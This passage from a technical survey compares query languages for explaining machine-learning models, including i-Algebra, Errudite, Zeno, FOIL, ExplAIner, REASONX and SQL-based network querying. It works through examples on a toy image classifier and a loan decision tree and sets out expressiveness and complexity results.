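The first three queries show that water counts towards "sandbar" only when sand is present. The fourth query is at layer 1, where the shortened network becomes 3·sand + 2·water − 3·mountain − 1 if the retraining data contain all eight combinations of visible and blacked-out features equally often. This network gives water a score of 2 even without sand, whereas the full model gives it 0, so the full model must combine sand and water after layer 1. Selection alone would not have revealed this, because the layer-1 map without a window is (3, 2, −3), the same as the full model's.

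The anti-join attributes the whole difference between the photographs to the sand. Water scores 0 because both photographs contain it, but the last query shows that it matters. Its scores sum to −2, and the output for an all-black image is 0, so the classifier now predicts "volcano". The user has to work this out from the map, since no i-Algebra statement returns the model's output.

Projecting onto the water keeps it and removes everything else, and the water then adds nothing to the output. Blanking out the water keeps everything else and lowers the output from 2 to −2, so the water adds 4 when everything else is present. The identity score of 2 is the average of these two contributions, 0 and 4. The user has to blank out the water to find out whether it is needed for the mistake.

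The user could also have written the last query as `select * from f(x) where {sand, mountain}`. The query language has no syntax for replacing or rotating part of an image, so the user has to edit the image separately, and the saved query does not record how it was edited.

Combining projection with anti-join is also ambiguous. Suppose the user restricts the comparison of *x* and *x*′ to the sand. Projection would make the surroundings black, giving the sand a score of 1, while anti-join would take the surroundings from *x*′, giving the sand a score of 5. The composition rules do not specify which is right.

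### Query languages for whole datasets

i-Algebra cannot answer the final question in the session, because each query names its inputs one by one. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), published two years earlier, describes a language for finding and testing groups of errors. Wu and colleagues used it on BiDAF, a network that answers a question by marking a phrase in a paragraph. Four of the ten participants in their user study suspected that BiDAF recognises the type of answer needed but can choose another phrase of that type instead of the correct one. For example, it might name the wrong composer when asked who wrote a piece of music.

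Wu and colleagues wrote this suspicion as a filter. One condition, `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))`, requires the correct answer and the model's prediction to be the same type of entity, such as a person or a date. The complete filter found 192 errors, or 5.7% of the total. Distractors hardly affected BiDAF's accuracy overall, although these errors alone seem to confirm the suspicion. Errudite also counts correct answers, and BiDAF was exactly right on 80% of questions whose answer was an entity and on 79% when the paragraph also contained a possible distractor.

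They then used a rewrite rule to replace the wrong answer with a meaningless symbol in all 192 paragraphs, and ran BiDAF again. It got 91 right, marked the same place as before in 45, and chose a different wrong answer in 56. Distractors therefore caused many of these errors, even though they did little damage on average. This is what-if analysis of a whole group, and the edit is part of the language, unlike in i-Algebra. Errudite's filters also take and return sets of examples, so users can filter the result again.

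Defining error categories in a precise language can also expose disagreements about what they mean. Wu and colleagues asked their participants, who all had experience with such models, to write queries recreating "imprecise answer boundaries", an error category from a published analysis. The participants rated their confidence in their versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but the groups they defined ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, while another required a minimum overlap with the correct answer.

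Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners and then built *Zeno*, which extends the approach to images, sound and other data. A programmer writes short Python functions that run the model, measure its performance, calculate new properties of each example or alter the examples. Other users can then filter the data by clicking, save a subset and set a test for it, such as accuracy above 70%. In one of four case studies, a researcher was auditing a breast cancer classifier on 6,635 images with very little descriptive data. The researcher added dozens of functions that measured properties of the images, and found that the classifier did significantly worse on dense tissue, which earlier scripts had not revealed. The case studies were one-hour sessions without a comparison group, so they show that Zeno can help find faults but not how much it helps.

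Filters of this kind work only for properties that a program can calculate. In a set of hotel reviews, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, found that searching for the word "location" caught only 6% of the comments about location, and a longer hand-written pattern caught 65%. Their tool, SemSlicer, has a language model judge each text instead. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) defines such a filter as a relational selection whose condition is in ordinary language:

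σ(*T*) = { *t* ∈ *T* | *M*(*t*, *e*) = True }

Here *T* is a table, *t* one of its rows, *e* the condition and *M* the language model. The result is also a table, so ordinary database operators can use it. But the same query may return different rows if *M* is a different language model. SemSlicer's best configuration, which included some human editing, averaged 76% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included examples.

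Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a current tool, Docent, that applies these ideas to records of AI agents at work. For example, an SQL query might pick 100 transcripts, a language model might summarise the mistakes in each, another query might gather the summaries, and a final model call might sort them into categories. Later queries can use the results of earlier model calls, whereas i-Algebra does not let later queries use its maps. A coding agent usually writes the SQL, which users can read to check what the tool did. Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if it isn't valid, and recommends using such comparisons to propose hypotheses, not to validate them. Docent's queries cover what agents did and wrote, but do not explain a network's output in terms of its features or layers.

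### Can a fixed set of operators cover users' questions?

Database researchers have had a formal standard for what a query language should be able to express since 1972. Codd's *Relational Completeness of Data Base Sublanguages* defined a reference language based on logic and showed how to translate its expressions into relational algebra. Researchers can judge a new query language by whether it expresses everything the reference language can. The standard has gaps. For example, basic relational algebra cannot add up a column, and SQL needed extra functions to do so. i-Algebra has no such reference language, so researchers have to measure its coverage on samples of questions.

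Yang and colleagues give an example of how to do this. They went through lists of suspected errors and tests to see how many an ordinary programmed filter could handle. They judged that four of the eight suspected errors in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another were hard to express as filters, as were 32 of the 41 tests for text models. These judgements were their own and favoured their tool, but the errors and tests came from other people's papers.

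Counting what people already do with a tool can overstate how well it covers the questions they have, because they may stick to the ones it makes easy. Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluations, and found that almost all the filters used existing labels or simple calculations such as text length.

i-Algebra does poorly on some of the questions that came up with earlier tools. It cannot find the most similar person who received a different prediction, as the What-If Tool can, because it has no way to search a dataset. Nor can it plot a score across a range of incomes, because it returns maps and not outputs. A user could check for reliance on snow in one wolf photograph after another, but i-Algebra would not count the results. To ask why a photograph is a "sandbar" and not a "volcano", the user has to redefine *f* as the difference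 between two scores, as in the session above.

These examples are not a representative sample, and Zhang and colleagues say their library can be extended. But a small set of operators can cover a wide range of questions only if users can keep combining them. i-Algebra's lack of closure limits this, so new kinds of questions will often need new operators.

A better test would use questions collected from people debugging their own models before they had seen the tool. Several users would then independently try to write each question as a query. The test would measure the share of questions they could express, how often their queries returned the same answer, and how often that answer was correct where the truth was known. The i-Algebra user studies do not measure any of this, because Zhang and colleagues supplied a query template for each of the three tasks, and none of the templates compared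 two inputs.

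## Logical languages that return guaranteed explanations

Codd based his reference language for databases on logic, and a group of researchers working mainly in Chile has designed logic-based languages for querying models. A query in one of these languages can check, for example, whether a model accepts every loan applicant who owns a house. The answer is provably correct for every input the statement covers, a guarantee that attribution maps don't provide. Computing these answers is manageable for decision trees but quickly becomes impractical for neural networks.

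### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Suppose a bank uses a small decision tree to decide on loans, answering up to three yes/no questions about each applicant. Each row below is one path through the tree.

| Stable job? | Repaid an earlier loan? | Owns a house? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | not tested | accept |
| yes | no | yes | accept |
| yes | no | no | reject |
| no | not tested | yes | accept |
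| no | not tested | no | reject |

An applicant is a list of three values in this order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A partial instance can leave values open, marked ⊥, so (⊥, ⊥, 1) stands for all house owners. The completions of (⊥, ⊥, 1) are the four full lists that fill in the open values. One partial instance subsumes another if it agrees with every value the other specifies. For example, (1, 1, 1) subsumes (⊥, ⊥, 1), written (⊥, ⊥, 1) ⊆ (1, 1, 1), but (1, 1, 0) does not.

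The tree accepts the applicant (1, 1, 1). A weak abductive explanation for this decision is a subset of the three values that guarantees acceptance whatever the other values are. It is an abductive explanation if dropping any of its values would break the guarantee, and a minimum abductive explanation if no other abductive explanation has fewer values.

The minimum abductive explanation is owning a house, (⊥, ⊥, 1), because the tree accepts all four completions of this partial instance. Specifying nothing is not enough, since the tree rejects (0, 0, 0). The partial instance (1, 1, ⊥) is also an abductive explanation, but a larger one. It needs both values because the tree rejects (1, 0, 0), which has only the job, and (0, 1, 0), which has only the repaid loan.

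The tree accepted this application after checking the job and the earlier loan, and never tested whether the applicant owned a house. An abductive explanation therefore describes which inputs lead to which decisions, and may not match the steps the model took.

With an all-zero baseline, the Shapley values for the same applicant are 0.17 for the job, 0.17 for the loan and 0.67 for the house. These values show that the house matters most, but not that it is sufficient. The abductive explanation settles the decision for half of all possible applicants, so it is informative in Günther and colleagues' sense.

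A contrastive explanation shows what would have to change by keeping as many of the applicant's values as possible while still allowing a different decision. The rejected applicant (1, 0, 0) has two such explanations, (1, 0, ⊥) and (1, ⊥, 0), because either buying a house or repaying a loan would lead to acceptance. Changing one value is not enough to get the accepted applicant (1, 1, 1) rejected. This applicant would have to lose the house and also lack either the job or the repaid loan.

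### FOIL

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces FOIL (first-order interpretability logic), which has only two predicates. Pos(*x*) means that *x* is a complete input that the model classifies as positive, and *x* ⊆ *y* means that *y* subsumes *x*. Users combine these with "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for every". The variables range over all partial instances. The loan tree has 27 of them, and a model with *n* yes/no features has 3ⁿ.

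One of their examples concerns a loan model with seven features, the fifth being whether the applicant has children and the sixth whether the applicant is married. The following query checks whether the bank could ever accept a married person without children:

∃*x* ( Pos(*x*) ∧ (⊥, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, 0, 1, ⊥) ⊆ *x* )

Another query checks whether a partial instance guarantees acceptance:

AllPos(*x*) = ∀*y* ( (*x* ⊆ *y* ∧ Full(*y*)) → Pos(*y*) )

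Full(*y*) means that *y* has no open values, and FOIL can define it from ⊆ alone. In the loan tree, AllPos is true of (⊥, ⊥, 1) and false of (1, ⊥, ⊥). FOIL can also define abductive explanations and a simple form of bias, in which two people who differ only in protected features such as gender get opposite decisions.

Arenas and colleagues also built a prototype with a more readable, SQL-like syntax. It accepts decision trees from scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library, and converts numerical features into yes/no ones. If a tree splits age at 16 and 24 and the query mentions 18, four intervals are enough, because neither the tree nor the query distinguishes ages within an interval. They ran 60 random queries on 24 trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves. The queries took 0.213 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds on a personal computer with 2 GB of memory.

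These timings are for the easier part of the language, in which a query's quantifiers are all "there exists" or all "for every". Arenas and colleagues proved that some other queries are much harder. For example, even for decision trees, it is NP-hard to check whether a partial instance has an accepted completion that would still be accepted no matter which single feature is changed.

### What FOIL cannot do

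Two theorems published in July 2026 show further difficulties. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove that FOIL cannot express minimum abductive explanations, even for decision trees. FOIL can check that (⊥, ⊥, 1) and (1, 1, ⊥) are both abductive explanations, because that only requires comparing each with its own parts. Finding the smaller one would require counting their values, which FOIL cannot do.

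The proof uses a model that accepts an input if every feature in its first block is 1 or every feature in its second block is 1. An input of all 1s has exactly two abductive explanations, one per block. The second block is a minimum explanation if the blocks are the same size, but not if it has one more feature than the first. For any proposed FOIL formula, the proof uses blocks so large that the formula gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

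The other theorem concerns running time. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The best-known example is SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Programs called SAT solvers often handle large formulas quickly, although none is known to be fast on every formula. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to problems in which "there exists" and "for every" alternate. For example, a bank might look for conditions it can fix so that, whatever the applicant does about the rest, some later decision is still possible. Each further alternation adds a level, and most researchers believe each level is harder than the one below.

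Arenas and colleagues show that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, there is a fixed FOIL query that is at least as hard to evaluate as any problem on that level, even for decision trees. Some FOIL queries therefore can't be evaluated with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, unless the hierarchy has fewer distinct levels than researchers believe.

### ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL

ExplAIner, the language that the same paper proposes, adds the ability to count and restricts the use of quantifiers. It has four predicates. Besides *x* ⊆ *y*, there is *x* ≼ *y*, which means that *x* has no more specified values than *y*. AllPos(*x*) and AllNeg(*x*) mean that the model accepts, or rejects, every completion of *x*. Queries are built in three layers:

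- The atomic layer uses only ⊆ and ≼, so its formulas do not depend on the model.
- The quantified layer adds AllPos, AllNeg and "there exists". It allows "for every" only over partial instances with a single specified value, of which there are two per feature.
- The top layer combines quantified formulas with "and", "or" and "not".

Negation in the top layer is what allows a query to state that no smaller explanation exists. Let wAXp(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is a weak abductive explanation for *x*, and let *z* ≺ *y* mean that *z* has strictly fewer values than *y*. Then *y* is a minimum abductive explanation for *x* if

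wAXp(*x*, *y*) ∧ ¬∃*z* ( *z* ≺ *y* ∧ wAXp(*x*, *z*) )

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the formula is false for *y* = (1, 1, ⊥), because *z* = (⊥, ⊥, 1) is a smaller explanation. It is true for *y* = (⊥, ⊥, 1).

ExplAIner can express all the abductive and contrastive explanations described above, including the smallest ones. It can also find the fewest changes that would alter a decision and the most changes that would leave it the same. For (1, 1, 1), both numbers are two, since the tree rejects (1, 0, 0) but accepts (0, 0, 1). Two other queries check whether a feature appears in every abductive explanation or in at least one. In the example, no feature appears in all of them, but each appears in at least one.

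Checking an ExplAIner query on a decision tree takes a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, which depends on the query but not on the size of the tree. Checking that an explanation is minimum takes one call, to search for a smaller *z*. A single call can still be slow in the worst case, and the same paper proves that this check is coNP-hard for decision trees, so probably no method is always fast.

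Checking a proposed explanation is easier than finding one. For some ExplAIner queries, even a polynomial number of SAT calls is probably not enough to find an answer, but it is always enough in Opt-FOIL, a smaller language. An Opt-FOIL query combines a condition from the quantified layer with an order of preference from the atomic layer. The answer is an input or partial instance that meets the condition, where no other that meets it is preferred.

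The method starts with any explanation that meets the condition and keeps looking for a better one. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), it uses the solver to set the features one at a time, trying 0, then 1, and leaving a feature open only if neither works. This first produces (1, 1, 1). A search for an explanation with fewer values then gives (1, 1, ⊥), and another gives (⊥, ⊥, 1). The next search fails, so the method stops. If the user had preferred one explanation to another when it was part of the other, rather than when it had fewer values, the method would have stopped at (1, 1, ⊥).

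Opt-FOIL also handles two requests that i-Algebra handles badly or not at all. First, a user can ask what two inputs share, in the form of a minimal partial instance that guarantees the decision for both applicants. None exists for (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because the tree accepts them for unrelated reasons. i-Algebra's join would average their Shapley maps and return (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which suggests that all three features are partly shared. Second, a user can build a query on an earlier answer. After getting (⊥, ⊥, 1), they can ask for an explanation that does not contain it and get (1, 1, ⊥).

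The 2026 results are mathematical and don't establish how fast the solver calls would run on real models. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) describes a related language for trees only, with an implementation that translates queries into formulas for a SAT solver. Its experiments used random synthetic data.

### Why neural networks are harder

All these bounds on SAT calls assume that AllPos and AllNeg are quick to check, as they are for a decision tree. To check AllPos for (⊥, ⊥, 1), a program follows every path compatible with owning a house and confirms that each ends in "accept". The work grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The results also cover some kinds of logical circuits for which the check is quick.

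A perceptron, which is a single artificial neuron, is easy to check too. The loan tree happens to make the same decisions as a perceptron that accepts an applicant when

job + loan + 2·house ≥ 2

We can check whether a partial instance guarantees acceptance by setting every open feature to the value that lowers the sum most, which is 0 here. For (⊥, ⊥, 1) the sum is still 2, so acceptance is guaranteed, but for (1, ⊥, ⊥) the sum is 1, so acceptance is not guaranteed.

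This shortcut fails for networks with hidden layers. A change that lowers one neuron's output may raise another's, so there may be no single worst setting to test. The problem is hard in general because a network with one hidden layer can represent any SAT formula written as a list of conditions, with one hidden neuron per condition and an output neuron that is positive only when all the conditions hold. Checking AllNeg for this network with every feature open means proving that the formula has no solution, which is coNP-complete. Reversing the network's output shows that AllPos is equally hard.

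Researchers instead use neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a region. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of features that, when held fixed, keep the predicted class the same while the other features vary within a chosen distance of the original input. A verifier checks each candidate set. This guarantee is narrower than that of AllPos, which covers every possible value of the features that aren't fixed. The restriction is probably unavoidable for images. Because adversarial inputs exist, an explanation that let the remaining pixels take any value might have to fix nearly all of the image.

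Even these narrower guarantees require a lot of computation. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports tests on handwritten digits with a network that had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, kept small to reduce the number of runs that timed out. The images were resized to between 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 pixels, so the largest had 2,500 pixels, compared with about 50,000 for ResNet50. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm that is up to ten times faster than earlier ones on small fully connected networks. On medium-sized networks, verifiers often cannot determine whether a feature matters, so the paper also introduces a definition of explanation that allows for unresolved features.

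### REASONX

Another way to get exact answers is to replace the network with a simpler model. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that answers queries about decision trees. The tree may be the model in use, or a surrogate trained to imitate another model across all inputs or only near one.

REASONX represents everything as sets of linear inequalities, including paths through a tree, descriptions of inputs and facts supplied by the user. Each set lists one or more alternatives, and each alternative is a group of inequalities that must hold together. Every operator returns another set of this kind, so the algebra is closed. There are seven operators:

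| Operator | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `inst` | the conditions under which a tree predicts a given class with at least a given confidence |
| `{U}` | conditions that the user supplies |
| `cross` | all combinations of the alternatives from several sets |
| `sat` | only the alternatives that are possible |
| π (projection) | the conditions on chosen features or inputs |
| `inf` | the conditions that minimise a quantity, such as the distance between two inputs |
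| `relax` | the same conditions with a tiny margin in place of each strict inequality |

State and colleagues illustrate the tool with a cup of water. The room temperature is *T*₁ degrees Celsius, and a heater adds *T*₂. The tree predicts "liquid" when 0 < *T*₁ + *T*₂ < 100. If the user knows only that the room is at −10 degrees, Shapley values cannot explain the case without a guess for *T*₂, because they need a complete input.

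In REASONX, `inst` supplies the condition for "liquid" and `{U}` supplies *T*₁ = −10. `cross` combines them, `sat` confirms that the combination is possible, and projection onto *T*₂ gives 10 < *T*₂ < 110. The same query for "not liquid" gives *T*₂ ≤ 10 or *T*₂ ≥ 110. (The paper prints 100 as the second limit, but at *T*₂ = 100 the cup would be at 90 degrees and still liquid.) The answer covers every possible heater setting.

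The user can then look for the smallest change that gives a different outcome. If the heater adds 20 degrees, `inf` finds that turning it down by 10 would freeze the water and turning it up by 90 would boil it. REASONX reports the nearest change for each alternative, and the user chooses between them. If the heater setting is unknown, a liquid cup and a frozen cup can be arbitrarily close but never identical, so there is no smallest distance. `relax` avoids this problem by keeping the liquid cup a tiny margin inside its limit.

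Closure is useful for comparing models. State and colleagues split a set of census records in half and trained one tree on each half to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, to simulate retraining on new data. For a 61-year-old man whom both trees placed in the lower group, they found which capital gains would change the first tree's prediction, then used that answer in a query about the second tree. Gains between 5,095.5 and 5,119 changed only the first tree's prediction. Someone who acted on the old model's advice could therefore remain in the lower group under the new one. i-Algebra can show two models' maps for this man, but cannot return the range of values on which they disagree.

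REASONX explains a decision by the path through the tree and does not look for abductive explanations. For the loan applicant (1, 1, 1), it would report the job and the repaid loan, but not the house. State and colleagues avoid abductive explanations because an input can have more than one, finding them can be slow, and a minimal explanation may stop being minimal after the user adds a condition. Abductive explanations are also undefined for a case like the cup, where the unknown values could lead to either prediction.

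### How REASONX compares with other tools

State and colleagues tested REASONX on 100 people from the same census data. The model to be explained was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and REASONX worked on a single surrogate tree. They compared its rules with those of Anchors, a tool that searches for a rule by repeatedly running the original model. With a required confidence of 95%, the results were:

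| | Anchors | REASONX, tree depth 3 | REASONX, tree depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got a rule | 100% | 70% | 76% |
| Average conditions per rule | 2.66 | 2.97 | 4.00 |
| Precision | 0.930 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Share of people a rule covers | 0.174 | 0.694 | 0.602 |
| Seconds per rule | 0.303 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

REASONX was about thirty times faster, and its rules were more precise and more general. But it gave no rule for at least 24 of the 100 people, and the other averages exclude them. If those people were the harder cases, the comparison overstates REASONX's advantage. State and colleagues attribute the rise in coverage at stricter confidence levels to the smaller number of answers.

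They also compared REASONX with DiCE, which looks for similar inputs that get a different prediction. The distance measure adds up the changes in all features, each of which can contribute at most 1. The closest examples from DiCE were 0.82 to 1.04 away on average, and those from REASONX were 0.05 to 0.07 away. These distances are not quite comparable either, because REASONX looks for the nearest point at which the surrogate changes its prediction, and XGBoost may not change its prediction there. DiCE always found an example, while REASONX found one for 96% of people.

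### Exact answers about the wrong model

When REASONX works on a surrogate, its answers are exact only for the surrogate. How far they apply to the original model depends on fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree. Across five datasets, depth-3 surrogate trees for XGBoost had fidelities of 77% to 98%, with 92% on the census data. Deeper trees agreed with XGBoost more often but gave longer rules.

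Surrogates trained near a single input are usually more faithful, but they also have limits. State and colleagues created nearby examples by varying only the continuous features, so their local explanations assume that all other features are fixed. If every nearby example gets the same prediction as the input, the surrogate cannot show what would change the decision. On one German credit dataset, local surrogates had a fidelity of 95%, but REASONX found a contrastive rule for only 65% of people.

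Agreement can also be poor in the region a user asks about even when the average is high. REASONX therefore estimates fidelity for each contrastive rule by sampling up to 10,000 inputs that satisfy it and running the original model on them. For one rule about the census data, the estimate was 99.8%. The samples are spread evenly over the region and ignore correlations between features, so they may include unlikely people and miss common ones.

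These tests do not show how well the approach works for deep networks. XGBoost is itself made of trees, so it may be easier to imitate with a single tree than a network would be. REASONX also works only with tabular data. To use it on photographs, someone would first have to describe them with features such as "sand" and "water", and the explanation would then also depend on how well those features capture what the network responds to. State and colleagues have not yet run a user study.

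The logical languages have a related weakness even when they work on the real model. AllPos covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, such as a person who has never had a loan but has repaid one. One impossible combination for which the model gives a different result is enough to make an explanation longer than a user needs. REASONX reduces this problem by letting users add facts about the world as conditions.

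For a bank that makes decisions with a tree, these tools are clearly better than attribution maps for establishing what is sufficient for a decision, or what would change it. For a deep network, the choice is between exact answers about a surrogate that imitates the network and approximate answers about the network itself. A surrogate is still useful for suggesting explanations, some of which are easy to test. Running the network once on a changed input is enough to check whether that change alters the prediction. A single run can also disprove a claim that certain features guarantee a prediction, but no practical number of runs can prove it. Proving it requires a verifier, and verifiers already fail to answer some questions about medium-sized networks.

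## Querying weights, activations and stored saliency maps as a database

The logical languages treat a network as something that accepts or rejects inputs, but a trained network is also a collection of numbers that a database can store. Analysts can then use SQL to run the network, inspect its parts or, in simple cases, prove that a property holds for every possible input. They can also store activations and saliency maps, and search thousands or millions of them for a pattern. These searches must be fast enough for interactive use, and speeding them up has become a research topic in itself.

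### A network in two tables

The networks in *SQL4NN* (Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2025) consist of units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the connection weights, then sums the results and adds a constant called its bias. A hidden unit then replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU. *SQL4NN* stores such a network in two tables. `Node` has a row for each unit and its bias, and `Edge` has a row for each connection and its weight. A third table, `Input`, holds the values to feed in.

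The following made-up network has seven units. When each feature is 0 or 1, it outputs sand + 4·sand·water − 3·mountain, the same as the classifier in the volcano photograph session.

| `src` | `dst` | `weight` |
|---|---|---|
| sand | h1 | 1 |
| water | h1 | 1 |
| sand | h2 | 1 |
| mountain | h3 | 1 |
| h1 | out | 4 |
| h2 | out | 1 |
| h3 | out | −3 |

The hidden unit h1 has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only when both sand and water are visible. All other biases are 0. Two statements run the network:

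```
create view Layer1 as
select n.id, greatest(0, n.bias + sum(e.weight * i.val)) as val
from Node n join Edge e on e.dst = n.id
            join Input i on i.in_id = e.src
group by n.id, n.bias;

select n.id, n.bias + sum(e.weight * h.val) as val
from Node n join Edge e on e.dst = n.id
            join Layer1 h on h.id = e.src
group by n.id, n.bias;
```

The first statement defines a view, a named query whose result other queries can use like a table. The volcano photograph shows all three features, so each hidden unit gets a value of 1. The second statement returns 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, and changing the water to 0 in `Input` gives −2. Both results match the earlier session. If the tables also have a column for the model's name, one query can run several networks on the same inputs.

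### Evaluation, verification and white-box queries

Gerarts and colleagues sort queries about models into three kinds. One kind, evaluation queries, runs stored networks on stored inputs. For their demonstration, they stored a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits and used SQL to read zip codes with it. A convolutional network applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image, and the `Edge` table needs a row for each use of a weight. A 3-by-3 grid has only 9 weights, but it fits into a 28-by-28-pixel image in 676 positions, so it takes 6,084 rows.

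They also treat attribution as evaluation. Their "poor man's" heat map sets each pixel to 0 in turn and records how much the output changes. In the sandbar network, the changes are 5 for sand, 4 for water and 3 for the mountain, whereas the Shapley values were 3, 2 and −3. Removing either sand or water eliminates their entire joint effect, so this method credits each with all of it. Recording only the size of each change also hides that the mountain counts against "sandbar".

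White-box queries examine a network's units and weights. An analyst can remove hidden units one at a time, just as the heat map removes pixels. Removing h1 lowers the output from 2 to −2, the same as removing the water, which identifies h1 as the unit that combines sand and water. In the earlier session, i-Algebra could show only that the combination happened after the first layer. Another white-box query, written in one line of SQL, finds units whose incoming weights are all close to zero. These units are candidates for deletion, but one with a positive bias still passes it on, so deleting that unit can change the output.

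Verification queries cover all possible inputs, for example whether a speed controller could ever output more than 70 mph. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends in it. If it has one hidden layer, each hidden unit can cause a bend where the input equals −bias/weight. Take

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − 2·ReLU(*x* − 1)

The line bends at inputs 0 and 1, where the outputs are 0 and 1. It is flat before the first bend and falls after the second, so the output never exceeds 1. Two rows of a table are therefore enough to bound the output for every input. In the demonstration, Gerarts and colleagues used this method on a network trained to approximate a sine wave, and computed its integral.

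Everything ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Computing the heat map in a single SQL query was too slow, so a Python program ran the 784 altered images separately. Running time grew with the square of the number of units per layer. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept and leaves large models for later.

### What each kind of access can express

Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, argues that a fixed set of explanation types is too limiting, so people need a flexible language in which they can refine their queries as they go. Zhang and colleagues made much the same case for i-Algebra, but unlike them, Grohe's group has worked out what its languages can and cannot express.

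Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, compare two languages. The first, FO(**R**), is a black-box language: it can use the function *F* that the network computes, but has no access to the units. It resembles FOIL, except that its variables range over real numbers. For example, the formula

∀*b*′ |*F*(*a*, *b*, *c*) − *F*(*a*, *b*′, *c*)| < ε

is true if no change to the second feature, however large, moves the output by ε or more. Another formula finds the smallest change that would get a rejected loan applicant *a* a score of at least 0.9:

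*F*(*x*) ≥ 0.9 ∧ ∀*y* ( *F*(*y*) ≥ 0.9 → *d*(*x*, *a*) ≤ *d*(*y*, *a*) )

Here *d* is a distance measure. The paper has "> 0.9" instead, but then the formula has no solution for a rejected applicant, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. For any *x* that scores above 0.9, there is another slightly closer to *a* that also scores above 0.9. REASONX needs its `relax` operator for a similar reason.

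FO(SUM) is a white-box language and an abstract version of SQL. Its variables range over the units of the network, and it can add up weights, biases and values calculated from them. The two SQL statements above correspond to an FO(SUM) expression.

Each language can express queries that the other cannot. With FO(SUM), a user can ask whether the first hidden layer has more than a million units, or which units could be removed without much effect on the output for a given input. FO(**R**) cannot express these queries, because networks of different sizes may compute the same function.

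FO(SUM) can also express some questions about the function itself that FO(**R**) cannot, such as whether its integral from 0 to 1 is zero. To prove this, Grohe and colleagues use functions that are zero except for narrow spikes of equal size, some pointing up and some down. The integral of such a function is zero exactly when it has as many upward spikes as downward ones, but first-order logic cannot compare two counts that may be arbitrarily large. FOIL has the same weakness with minimum explanations.

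Conversely, FO(**R**) can easily express *F*(0) = 0, but FO(SUM) cannot when network depth is unlimited. An FO(SUM) formula can examine only limited neighbourhoods of the network. Replacing a connection with a long chain of units can leave the relevant parts too far apart for the formula to examine together, without changing the function. With unlimited depth, FO(SUM) can express only those questions about the function that have the same answer for every network.

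The main theorem shows that this obstacle disappears when the depth is known. For any fixed number of inputs and layers, FO(SUM) can express every linear FO(**R**) query. A linear query can add variables and multiply them by constants, but can't multiply two variables together. The loan query is linear if *d* adds up the changes in the features or takes the largest one, but not if *d* is straight-line distance.

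The proof divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and names them with groups of units, so that "for every input" becomes "for every group of units". Grohe and colleagues summarise the result as "SQL can verify neural networks", but the number of regions limits its practical use. Ten units in a single hidden layer can divide a line into at most 11 pieces and a plane into at most 56. With 100 units and the 784 pixels of a digit image, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ regions, more than 10³⁰. This helps explain why the SQL4NN demonstration verified a one-input network.

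### What recursion adds and costs

The two SQL statements work only for a network with one hidden layer. *SQL4NN* handles other depths with SQL's recursive queries, which apply a rule repeatedly until nothing changes. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, add this ability to FO(SUM) and call the result IFP(SUM). In the new language, one rule evaluates a network of any depth:

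- an input unit takes its input value;
- an output unit *u* takes the value *b*(*u*) + Σ *w*(*v*, *u*)·eval(*v*), summed over the units *v* that feed into it;
- a hidden unit takes the ReLU of the same sum.

All values start as undefined, and a sum is undefined if any of its terms is. In the sandbar network, the inputs get their values in the first round, the hidden units in the second and the output in the third. The process must stop because a value never changes once it is defined.

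Unrestricted recursion can produce enormous numbers. Repeatedly squaring 2 gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ after *n* steps, which has more than a billion binary digits after 30 steps. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a scalar version of IFP(SUM) that cannot multiply two recursively computed values or divide by one. It still allows the evaluation rule, which only multiplies computed values by stored weights. If the weights are fractions, every scalar query runs in time polynomial in the size of the stored network.

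Whether a network ever outputs a nonzero value can be written as a simple linear black-box query, ∃*x* *F*(*x*) ≠ 0, but answering it is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. The proof uses a network that treats the binary digits of its input as truth values and tests whether they satisfy a SAT formula. Scalar IFP(SUM) therefore cannot express this query unless P = NP.

Grohe and colleagues conjecture that full IFP(SUM) also cannot express every query that the linear black-box language can. They show that an even stronger language, which can repeatedly build new tables, can express them all, and they compare it to a "nuclear option". All these results are for ReLU networks of the kind shown above. Extending them to transformers, the usual architecture of language models, is future work.

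### How long users have to wait

Interactive tools need queries that run a network on many inputs, and running the network takes most of the query time. *DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) reports the time taken to search 10,000 photographs for those most similar to a given one, based on three units in a late layer of ResNet50. The search took 121.6 seconds on a machine with an Nvidia K80 graphics processor, and running the network took all but 0.2 seconds of that.

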